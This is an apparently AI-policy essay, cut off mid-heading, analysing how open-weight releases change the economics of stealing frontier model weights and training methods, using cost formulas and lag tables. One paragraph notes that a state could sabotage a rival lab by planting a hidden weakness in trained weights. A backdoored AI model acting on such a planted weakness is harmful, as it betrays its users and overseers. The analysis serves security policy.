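Even if a stolen model is far better than the free one, the thief still has to pay to run it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), argues that this expense may greatly reduce the value of stealing weights. Developers used to improve models mainly by using more computing during training. Since OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, they have also improved answers by letting a model work for longer on each question. Running a trained model, which is called inference, takes computing every time somebody uses it.

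Ord imagines that training stays at about the scale of GPT-4 while the computing per use grows a hundredfold. Someone who steals the weights then avoids the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, which Ord puts at about a quarter of what it was a year earlier. The thief still has to pay for inference, which would be "the lion's share" of the total cost for anyone who used the model as heavily as a leading lab's customers do. Open weights that need enormous amounts of computing are also less useful to the people who download them, and less dangerous if misused.

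Ord's appendix gives a rough formula for when this matters. Training requires about *N* × *D* in computing, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. Answering *d* questions requires about *d* × *N* × *I*, where *I* is the number of tokens per answer. Both amounts are proportional to *N*, so inference uses more computing than training once the model has produced more tokens than it trained on. Ord uses 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer as typical figures for a model like GPT-4, so inference overtakes training after 10 billion answers. The following table uses these figures and ignores the later stages of training.

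| Use of the stolen model | Share of total computing that theft saves, at 1,000 tokens per answer | At 100,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million answers, for a small group | 99.99% | 99% |
| 100 billion answers, for a very large service | 9% | 0.1% |

Longer answers make theft almost pointless for the large service but hardly affect the small group. Ord's revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), puts the imagined plateau at GPT-5 and says that the value of securing weights falls only "somewhat". It makes a similar exception for someone who wants help with a few hard tasks, such as getting hold of a biological weapon, because they can afford a lot of computing for each one. Ord adds that more models become good enough for such tasks if extra computing improves their answers.

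Ord means this as a warning about misuse, but it also weakens the incentive to steal a model, because free models are among those that become good enough. Ord's earlier paper suggests a rule of thumb in which a tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in training. By this rule, a free model trained with a tenth of the computing needs about 27 times as much inference to match the stolen one. A small group with ten questions could easily pay for that, but a state that wants to read a whole country's messages could not. The rule has limits, since many methods stop improving answers after a while, and a weaker model can't do some tasks however long it works on them.

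Ord compares stealing a model with training one, but a thief may be able to download a free model instead. The thief would then pay for inference either way, so much of that cost doesn't affect how much more a stolen model is worth than a free one. High inference costs can even make theft more attractive. Suppose a state spends $1 billion a month running a free model, and a stolen model could do the same work with 20% less computing. The theft would save the state $200 million a month, and more if it spent more on inference. The thief gains much less if the stolen model is better only because it works longer on each task. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason to expect both stolen and open weights to be worth less in absolute terms, but a weaker reason to expect less theft once a good open model exists.

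Spending figures from 2025 and 2026 partly support Ord's prediction. Inference is certainly a large expense. OpenAI's split between research and inference was roughly even in 2025, after a year in which more of its computing went to research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, and $2.7 billion on inference. Activant Capital, an investment firm, says inference accounts for about two thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from one third in 2023, though an investor's market report is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's estimates.

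But spending on research has not levelled off as Ord's scenario requires. OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget for 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 budget, so its research spending would also have tripled if the split stayed the same. According to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the previous quarter. That figure combines research and inference, so it doesn't show whether research spending levelled off. At the 2025 proportions, somebody who stole a model and used it on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic would still avoid 50% to 60% of the computing bill, because inference did not yet make up most of it. Most thieves would use the model far less than these companies do, so they would avoid a larger share.

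The burden may also be temporary. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord's later work, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds.

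This objection is stronger for an ordinary customer than for a thief. If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, they fall only about two- to threefold in six months, and by then the thief's advantage may be over. Part of the fall also comes from new, smaller models that do the work of larger ones, which doesn't help a thief running the old model. A thief therefore pays the most for inference when the stolen model is most valuable. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) also notes that falling costs per task haven't reduced total spending, because people use the models so much more.

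Computing is also scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla's estimate that the number of tokens the world can produce grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to grow about tenfold. Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter computing at short notice, which it told investors costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year contracts. A thief who doesn't know when, or whether, a theft will succeed can hardly sign such a contract in advance. The thief would have to pay the higher price or take chips from other work, which reduces *v* for everybody except states with chips to spare.

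### What the formula leaves out

Some spies want to damage a model rather than copy it. A state that is behind could corrupt a rival's training run, delete data or plant a hidden weakness in the finished weights. A free model doesn't reduce the benefit of sabotage the way it reduces the benefit of theft, because sabotage pays off by harming the rival. Sabotage could even become more tempting if open models let the weaker state almost catch up, since a three-month delay at the leading lab might then be enough to put the weaker state ahead.

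The formula also assumes a known expected punishment, but a lab may not tell anyone that it has lost a model, because customers and investors might leave and other thieves might learn where it is weak. If the spies in the first example can count on the lab's silence, they need not fear sanctions, and their cost falls from $60 million to $10 million. The break-even lead drops from four months to about 20 days, and a theft with a two-month lead makes $20 million instead of losing $30 million. The lab's silence helps the spies as much as extending their lead from two months to more than five would, so a policy of reporting thefts might discourage spies about as much as a strong open release does.

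Finally, labs respond to theft and to the threat of it. Banerjee suggests that a lab would tighten its security so much after a theft that the attacker might have only one chance, though Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if there were many. If there is only one, stealing today's model means giving up next year's, so a patient spy would wait for an exceptional model. A lab with a shorter lead could also spend less on protecting its model, since it has less to lose. Suppose the lead falls from four months to two and weaker security raises the thief's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6. The thief's expected benefit is still $60 million, as it was before the open release.

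## Does open release turn spies towards unreleased models?

Critics of open release accept that it makes the models a lab already sells less worth stealing. But the lab often has a better, unreleased model that no free model matches yet. The critics therefore predict that spies will shift from the models that open weights have matched to better models that have no open equivalent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought that stealing GPT-4 would not help the Chinese government much, and that the weights that most needed protection were those of much more capable future models. He was writing about the growing power of closed models, not about open release, but a good free model gives thieves another reason to ignore older closed ones. The strength of this argument depends on how far unreleased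 models are ahead of free ones, and on what a spy could do with the extra capability.

### How far behind are open models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days each major open model trails closed models. The count runs from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the testing company Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

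By this count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier at its release in July 2026. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, so Kimi K3 was not unusually close. According to Axios, the alarm over Kimi K3 set off the industry's open letter in defence of open weights. That alarm probably came more from the model's low cost and Chinese origin than from its closeness to the frontier.

Epoch AI instead averages the lag over time, and puts it at four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The rule is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it wins at least 5% of the comparisons when Epoch AI resamples the test results. If the open model has to score higher outright, the average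 lag is six months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a similar comparison for hacking alone.

| Comparison | Date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo (the best American open model) | 1 December 2026 | 175 days |
| Epoch AI, many abilities combined | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
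| Barry, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch AI suspects that the developers of open models do this more. A spy agency wants a model for its own problems, which no developer has seen, so the longer lag is probably a better guide to what it would gain from theft.

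The 64-day figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is also shorter than the time many stolen models would have stayed ahead of open ones. The 64 days run from 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched. Claude Fable 5 had been available since 9 June, and none of the open models that Raschka describes reached its level before Kimi K3.1 Pro did on 4 November. Someone who stole Fable 5 on its first day would have been ahead for 148 days.

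A lag of a given number of months can mean a small or large gap in ability. In the spring of 2026, open models lagged by an average of four months, which corresponded to eight points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI reported a score of 166 for Fable 5.1 in October and, by 11 November, a score of 174 for Fable 5.2, so Anthropic had gained eight points in about ten weeks. Two models are weak evidence of a trend. But if the best models keep improving this fast, an open model ten weeks behind will be as far below the best as one four months behind was in the spring.

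### Public comparisons leave out the best models

These figures all compare open models with closed models that customers can already use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI adds that leading labs sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Lead time starts when a model exists, so it includes the months before release.

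Claude Mythos Preview shows how much difference those months can make. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to help them secure their software. It did not release Fable 5 to the public until 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model of the same class with added safeguards.

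If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, a thief who stole it on 7 April would have been ahead of the open models in Raschka's comparison for 211 days, or about seven months. Counting from the launch of Fable 5 gives a lead of only five months. Even seven months underestimates the possible lead, because Anthropic had the model before announcing it.

Similarly, the closed model that Kimi K3 matched in July had come out around April, when Anthropic already had Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 was therefore 95 days behind what the public could use, but further behind what Anthropic had.

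### What a spy would gain

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, was two or three months ahead of it. The benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, turning a known flaw in a program into a working attack.

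In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute found significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. An agency that breaks into foreign networks would have good reason to want such a model.

The agency would gain less if it mainly wanted to find new flaws. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

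The value of the theft would also have depended on its timing, because a secret model isn't necessarily much better than a public one. According to Epoch AI, an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was much weaker than the April version and about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. A spy who stole that checkpoint would have had a model little better than the one OpenAI was about to sell to the public, though the spy could have used it without monitoring or safeguards.

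In October 2026, OpenAI showed how much an unreleased model can do by posting 722 mathematical manuscripts the model had written. They solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that three of the manuscripts contained a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

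Anybody who read the papers could tell that OpenAI had a secret model capable of original research. OpenAI published the theorems, so a thief would not need to steal the model to get them, but an intelligence service might want to use it on problems whose answers nobody will publish.

### The stolen researcher

Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of a model that can do AI research. In his scenario, an American lab is close to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. China steals the model's weights and uses them to automate its own research. China, which had been far behind, catches up, and the two countries race with little time for safety precautions. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of one or two months would leave none.

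A stolen model that was good enough at research would be worth more to a country that is behind than most free models are. Astral Codex Ten observes that people who have an open-weight model can use it but cannot improve on it the way a frontier lab can. The stolen model could help them make those improvements.

Aschenbrenner also expected open models to fall much further behind the closed frontier within a couple of years. By public measures, the lag has hardly grown. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. It finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

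The forecast about automated research has been more accurate. METR, which evaluates AI models, concludes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

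The estimate is uncertain, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which are less common in real research.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looks only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That reading no longer holds once internal models are included. This is a reason to distrust Mozilla's figures as a guide to the future, since open models may be catching up with the public frontier while the labs' internal models move further ahead.

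Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore can't check much of the case for the estimate. But the redactions are also evidence about the incentive to spy, because they suggest that Anthropic thinks it has secrets that would help its rivals, even though everyone can download a good model. However, a company may exaggerate the value of its secrets, and it has little to lose by keeping too many.

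METR's estimate allows a rough calculation of what a stolen research model would be worth. If research is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, the lab makes two months of progress a month at the old pace, and would make 1.2 without AI. Suppose another country has the same chips and staff, and the best free model gives it half of the benefit from AI. It then makes 1.6 months of progress a month. The stolen model would add 0.4 months of progress for each month of lead time, or 3.2 months over an eight-month lead. If research is actually only 1.4 times as fast as before, the stolen model would add about 1.3 months over the same lead.

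Even the smaller gain could justify an expensive operation, but neither gain would eliminate a lead of a year or two. Aschenbrenner's scenario requires a model that speeds up research much more than METR thinks Anthropic's models did in October 2026. Labs may build one soon. METR (2026), in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If that is even roughly right, an agency might want to get spies into a lab now, before the model it most wants to steal exists.

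A shortage of chips would also limit what China could do with a stolen model that can do AI research. Epoch AI reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Aschenbrenner expected that China might eventually outbuild the United States. Until it does, stealing the model would probably narrow the American lead without ending it.

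### Are unreleased models well hidden and soon out of date?

Supporters of open release can reply that an unreleased model is hard to steal, because few people have access to it, and that a free model will soon overtake it. If so, spies who lose interest in released models have little reason to target unreleased ones instead.

Few people can use a model while it is in training, but more can once it is deployed. Mozilla, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Amazon's cloud business used Mythos Preview while the public could not. Such companies could send requests to the model without holding its weights, and a spy who stole an employee's password might have been able to do the same.

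Labs also use their unreleased models heavily. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. A model that does much of a lab's research has to run on many machines, and Aschenbrenner argued that these need the same protection as those used for training. The more a model speeds up research, the more widely a lab will want to use it, so the models most worth stealing may not be especially well hidden. They are still probably harder to steal than released models, which often also run in other companies' data centres.

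How quickly open models catch up with closed ones depends on what the spy wants to do. In October 2026, the best open model at hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry found that it scored about as well as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was a large jump, so GLM-5.3 may have matched only the models that came just before Mythos Preview.

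A responsible open release may do less to reduce the incentive to steal a closed model than its general scores suggest. Developers who publish weights have good reasons to leave out dangerous abilities, and spies are likely to want exactly those. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

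But free models may already be good enough for many criminals. In an Epoch AI test, GLM-5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users. A state that wants to exploit flaws that nobody has started to fix may still have a reason to steal a better model.

Having a stolen model overtaken also matters less to spies with lasting access to a lab, because they can steal its successor. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes open models as perpetually catching up because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

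### A shift in theft or an increase?

Open release could turn spies towards unreleased models without increasing spying, because a better free model also reduces what they gain by stealing an unreleased one.

Suppose a lab's released model is worth $100 million to a spy agency, and its unreleased successor is worth $140 million. The agency has a 50% chance of stealing the released model and a 25% chance of stealing the successor, and either attempt costs $5 million. At first, the best free model is worth $40 million to the agency. Then someone publishes one worth $90 million.

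| Target | Expected gain when the free model is worth $40m | Expected gain when the free model is worth $90m |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.5 × $60m − $5m = $25m | 0.5 × $10m − $5m = $0 |
| Unreleased successor | 0.25 × $100m − $5m = $20m | 0.25 × $50m − $5m = $7.5m |

The agency switches to the successor, as the critics predict. But its best option is now worth $7.5 million instead of $25 million, so it has less reason to spy. If each attempt cost $15 million, the agency would have tried to steal the released model while it was still closed, but would not try to steal the successor.

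In this example, the agency switches only because the model on sale is easier to steal, which made it the better target before the open release. If the agency had a 50% chance of stealing either model, it would have preferred the successor from the start, and the open release would have lowered the value of each attempt by the same $25 million. Spies are therefore most likely to turn towards unreleased models at labs that guard those models much better than the ones they sell. If a lab guards both equally badly, capable spies are probably after its unreleased models already.

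Open release could still increase theft by making it cheaper. A free model that can hack a browser for $1,000 can also help someone break into a lab. If that help cuts the cost of an attempt from $15 million to $7 million, stealing the successor is worth 0.25 × $50 million − $7 million = $5.5 million. A theft that open release would have prevented at the original cost then goes ahead. The lab can also use free models to find its own weaknesses, so the cost may not fall this much.

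Competition from free models could also lead labs to keep their best models secret for longer. If customers will soon be able to download an equally good model, a lab may earn more by using its best model for research than by selling it. Suppose the lab keeps the successor secret until it is worth $240 million to the spies. Stealing it would then have an expected gain of $32.5 million, more than that of any theft before the open release. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, not because of competition from free models.

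Progress inside the labs can make unreleased models more valuable whether or not anyone publishes weights. METR's assessment suggests that this progress has sped up over the same period in which open models became very good. If spies are more interested in unreleased models than they were a few years ago, the main reason may be that these models are better, and spies might have gone after them even if no open models had been available.

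## Which secrets stay valuable after weights are published?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner played down the possible theft of GPT-4 because a thief would get the model without the recipe for making it. An open release likewise gives everyone the model, while its developer keeps much of the knowledge used to make it. Spies would no longer need to steal that model, but they may still want to know how to build a better one.

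### What the weights reveal

A released model usually comes with a configuration file that software needs to run it, and anyone can read the architecture from that file. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) used Kimi K3's file to report that the model has 93 layers. Each layer uses attention to relate each word to the earlier ones, and 69 layers use a form that takes less computation than the form in the other 24. The paper could not give such details for another large model because its developer had previewed it that month without disclosing the layout.

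Published weights reveal much less about how a model was trained. They are the sum of hundreds of thousands of small adjustments, and very different sequences of adjustments can produce equally good models. The file doesn't record which documents the developer used, in what proportions, or how large each adjustment was. One reader of Banerjee's post suggests that weights might reveal some of the training data. This is plausible because models can reproduce memorised passages, but a reproduced passage doesn't show how much similar text the developer used.

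Failed experiments can be expensive, but they leave no trace in the published weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek estimated that the computing for the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, which excludes earlier research and trial runs. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because DeepSeek can use the same chips for many models. Still, a rival who knew which ideas DeepSeek had tried and dropped could save a lot of computing.

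A rival can also learn little from the weights about the software that keeps thousands of chips busy during training, or about the tasks a developer uses for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives rewards for good answers. But it can get some of the benefit of those tasks without seeing them. Anyone with the weights can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, and can train another model to match those probabilities. DeepSeek used this kind of distillation to merge more than ten specialist models into V4. A model trained this way will usually be no better than the one it copies, whereas the original tasks could help train a better one.

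### What DeepSeek and Moonshot published

Developers of open models often publish technical reports, which reveal much more about training than the weights do. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is unusually detailed. It gives the amount of training text (33 trillion tokens) and the settings of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. It also explains how DeepSeek dealt with sudden jumps in the model's error during training. Going back to an earlier saved copy didn't stop the jumps from recurring, but two other techniques did, although DeepSeek admits it doesn't fully understand why. Without the report, a spy would have had to get this know-how from an engineer.

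The report is much vaguer about data. It lists broad categories, such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, but doesn't give their proportions. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, using "domain-specific prompts and reward signals" that the report describes only in outline.

In its launch post for Kimi K3, Moonshot credits the new architecture and "refined training and data recipes" with making the model about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2 (Kimi, 2026). The post names the architectural changes but doesn't give the recipes. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), followed on 27 July with much more detail. Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that one architectural change adds about 4% to the cost of training the model and 2% to the cost of running it.

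Moonshot also released six software repositories, according to *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's study notes on the release. The repositories include code for running attention efficiently on chips, a library for spreading the model across many chips, and the platform of sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) in which the model practised its tasks. But Moonshot withheld the training datasets and described only how it collected them, so Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* concludes that nobody could reproduce the training from scratch.

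| | DeepSeek-V4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Published in detail | Published in detail |
| Training settings | Optimiser settings, learning rates, batch sizes and token totals | Optimiser design, and four stages that lengthen the text the model can handle |
| Data | Broad categories, without proportions | Collection methods, without the datasets |
| Reinforcement learning | The algorithm and how the specialists were merged, without the task sets | Nine specialists, covering three fields at three levels of effort, and the sandbox software |
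| Failed experiments | Some that led to a fix | Some that led to a design choice |

Both companies mostly report failures they learned to avoid. Moonshot, for example, first built K3's image-processing component from an existing model, found the training unstable, and trained the component from scratch instead. Ideas that never worked are less likely to appear in a report, though a rival would save just as much by knowing about them.

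These two reports are more informative than many. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which also cover subjects such as how customers use a model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish weights, but they averaged 30 points, compared with about 41 for all 13 companies. The companies disclosed least about training data and computing. IBM scored 95, so other companies could choose to disclose more.

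### How much are training methods worth?

Aschenbrenner argued that stealing a leading lab's methods could be worth more to China than ten times as many chips. The argument relies on the idea of "effective compute", in which a method that halves the computing needed for a given result counts the same as doubling the number of chips. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, another essay in the *Situational Awareness* series, measures progress in both chips and methods on this scale. Aschenbrenner estimated that methods improve by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) a year, with further gains from better ways of using a trained model.

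If a lab's methods are *L* years ahead and improve by a factor of *g* a year, stealing them multiplies the thief's effective computing by *g*^*L*. With *g* at 3.2, stealing methods two years ahead multiplies it by about 10, and four years ahead by about 100. Aschenbrenner's range of 10 to 100 comes from his expectation that American labs would be years ahead if they kept their secrets. He also thought that American export controls might raise the cost of computing for Chinese labs about threefold, which stealing methods one year ahead would offset.

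He also thought the multiple might understate the danger. He expected labs to run short of useful text to train on. A country without the new methods for getting past this "data wall" would then be unable to build better models, however many chips it had.

The multiple is very sensitive to both *g* and *L*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of about 10 for *g*, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

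| Yearly improvement (*g*) | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 1 year | Lead of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3.2 (Aschenbrenner) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 10 (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |

Aschenbrenner's tenfold gain looks quite reasonable given Epoch AI's guess, since a one-year lead would be enough to produce it. But the guess includes better data as well as better algorithms, and Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of the progress. An improved dataset is much harder to steal than an idea that can be explained in a conversation. A lab's rivals can also buy or generate good data. Surge AI, which sells training data, reportedly had revenue of more than $1 billion.

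Some methods are also worth much less to a thief with few chips. In one experiment that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer (the architecture behind modern language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs, and 26 times as efficient in runs that used 30 times as much computing. A country that stole such a method to make up for a shortage of chips would get less out of it than the lab that invented it.

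Kimi K2 appeared in July 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, so Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain in efficiency took about a year. As a rough check, this is close to Aschenbrenner's 3.2, although the 2.5 figure probably leaves out most of the improvement in later stages of training. Someone who had stolen all of Moonshot's new methods a year early would have got roughly the benefit of 2.5 times as many chips.

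The lead in methods is harder to estimate, because a lab can also be ahead because it has more chips. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model three to six months behind the best closed models at reasoning. If DeepSeek managed that with much less computing, American methods may not have been far ahead of its own. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, DeepSeek's earlier models competed with leading American ones using about a tenth of the computing, partly through distillation. A lead in methods of about six months, equivalent to two or three times the computing, therefore seems more likely than Aschenbrenner's factor of ten or more. Even the smaller gain would be worth billions of dollars to a country that can't buy the extra chips.

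### How fast do methods spread?

Published methods spread quickly. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a model with 688 billion weights that uses DeepSeek's method of compressing attention and another team's 2025 method of filtering the attention output. Its developers chose the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that work in parallel, partly based on results Moonshot published in 2025. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from another developer, describes a model that copies the proportions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and DeepSeek's way of dividing a model into experts, small sub-networks of which only a few handle each token.

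DeepSeek and Moonshot also borrow from each other and from the same sources. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes Moonshot's changes to Muon, an optimiser other researchers published in 2024, and a year later DeepSeek trained V4 with a version of Muon. DeepSeek cites a 2025 OpenAI publication for one of its two fixes for unstable training, which limits extreme values inside the model. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces K3's compressed attention and its way of sharing work among experts to DeepSeek. Moonshot has since improved the work-sharing method, so anyone who had stolen DeepSeek's version would now have an outdated one.

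These examples probably understate the speed. Training a large model and writing the report take months, so developers must have learned each method well before they published a model that uses it.

The value of secret methods is harder to track. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending partly on whether outsiders can notice them. OpenAI's customers could see that o1 reasoned at length before it answered, and DeepSeek had a comparable model within months. But a trick that makes training cheaper may leave no sign in the model's answers, so a rival would have to discover it independently.

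The forum post *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* doubts that labs have much "secret sauce". Its main evidence is that open models stay close behind closed ones despite being trained with less compute and worse data. The author concedes that open developers keep their data mixes secret but doesn't consider the mixes very important. Epoch AI's view that better data drives most progress seems to contradict this, but both could be right if many developers can put together good data without copying anyone's mix.

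The post's argument is strongest for older methods. A spy would want the newest ones, which are worth stealing in their first months even if rivals rediscover them within a year. Anthropic seems to think it has such methods, since it redacted parts of METR's assessment. Still, fast rediscovery limits how much a single theft is worth.

### When does open release reduce the theft of methods?

A published training recipe substitutes for a stolen one. *DeepSeek-V4* includes settings that anyone training a similar model would otherwise have to find by experiment or steal. Published know-how helps even when it is incomplete. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* finds that Megatron-LM, an older release of code for training large models, probably made it much easier for teams with less engineering talent to build models like GPT-3. One engineer who used it called it frustrating to work with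 but "really fast". The code did little to reduce the cost of computing.

A published model can also make stolen methods more valuable. Developers train a base model on vast amounts of text, then improve it with further training, much of it reinforcement learning. Someone who steals methods for the second stage needs a good model to use them on, and open release provides one for free. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that cheap methods of this kind could let even small teams that lack the resources to train such a model improve a public one.

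Outsiders can already further train released models on a large scale. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team outside DeepSeek further trained all the weights of DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Moonshot's free sandbox software could also help a thief use tasks stolen from another lab. Released weights aren't always an ideal starting point, though. For example, Moonshot released the model described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) as it stood after the second stage of training, so a thief might have to undo some of that training first.

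Publishing weights raises the value of secret pretraining methods much less than the value of methods that can be applied to an already trained model. A thief who steals a better way of choosing pretraining text can't apply it to a model that has already been pretrained. The thief would have to train a new model, and the published one would be little help except as a source of training data.

A simple formula shows which effect is larger. Let *V* be the value of a closed lab's methods to a thief who has a good model to use them on, and let *B* be what the thief would have to spend to train such a model. Before an open release, theft is worth *V* − *B*, or nothing if *B* is larger than *V*. Suppose the release makes a good model free and its technical report discloses methods that account for a share *s* of *V*. Theft is then worth (1 − *s*) × *V*. If theft was already worthwhile, the release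 makes it more attractive when *B* is greater than *s* × *V*.

The table leaves out the cost of the theft itself, and its numbers are invented.

| Thief | *V* | *B* | Worth of theft before the release | After release of weights only (*s* = 0) | After release of weights and a recipe (*s* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign lab that trains its own models anyway | $200m | $0 | $200m | $200m | $80m |
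| Company that would need to train a model specially | $200m | $120m | $80m | $200m | $80m |
| Small state agency | $100m | $150m | $0 | $100m | $40m |

Releasing only the weights makes the company and the agency more interested in stealing the methods and leaves the foreign lab's interest unchanged. Releasing the recipe as well makes theft much less attractive to the foreign lab and cancels out the complement effect for the company. The agency had no use for the methods before the weights were released, but now has some reason to steal them whether or not the recipe is published.

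The share *s* is probably well below 0.6 for the most valuable secrets, because a lab's best methods are the ones nobody else has published. That weakens the substitute effect for the methods spies most want. But the complement effect is probably small for the most capable spies. China already has several labs that train strong models, so a free model saves it little. The thieves who benefit most from a free model tend to be small and less able to break into a lab, although they could still buy a stolen method.

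### Hiring instead of stealing

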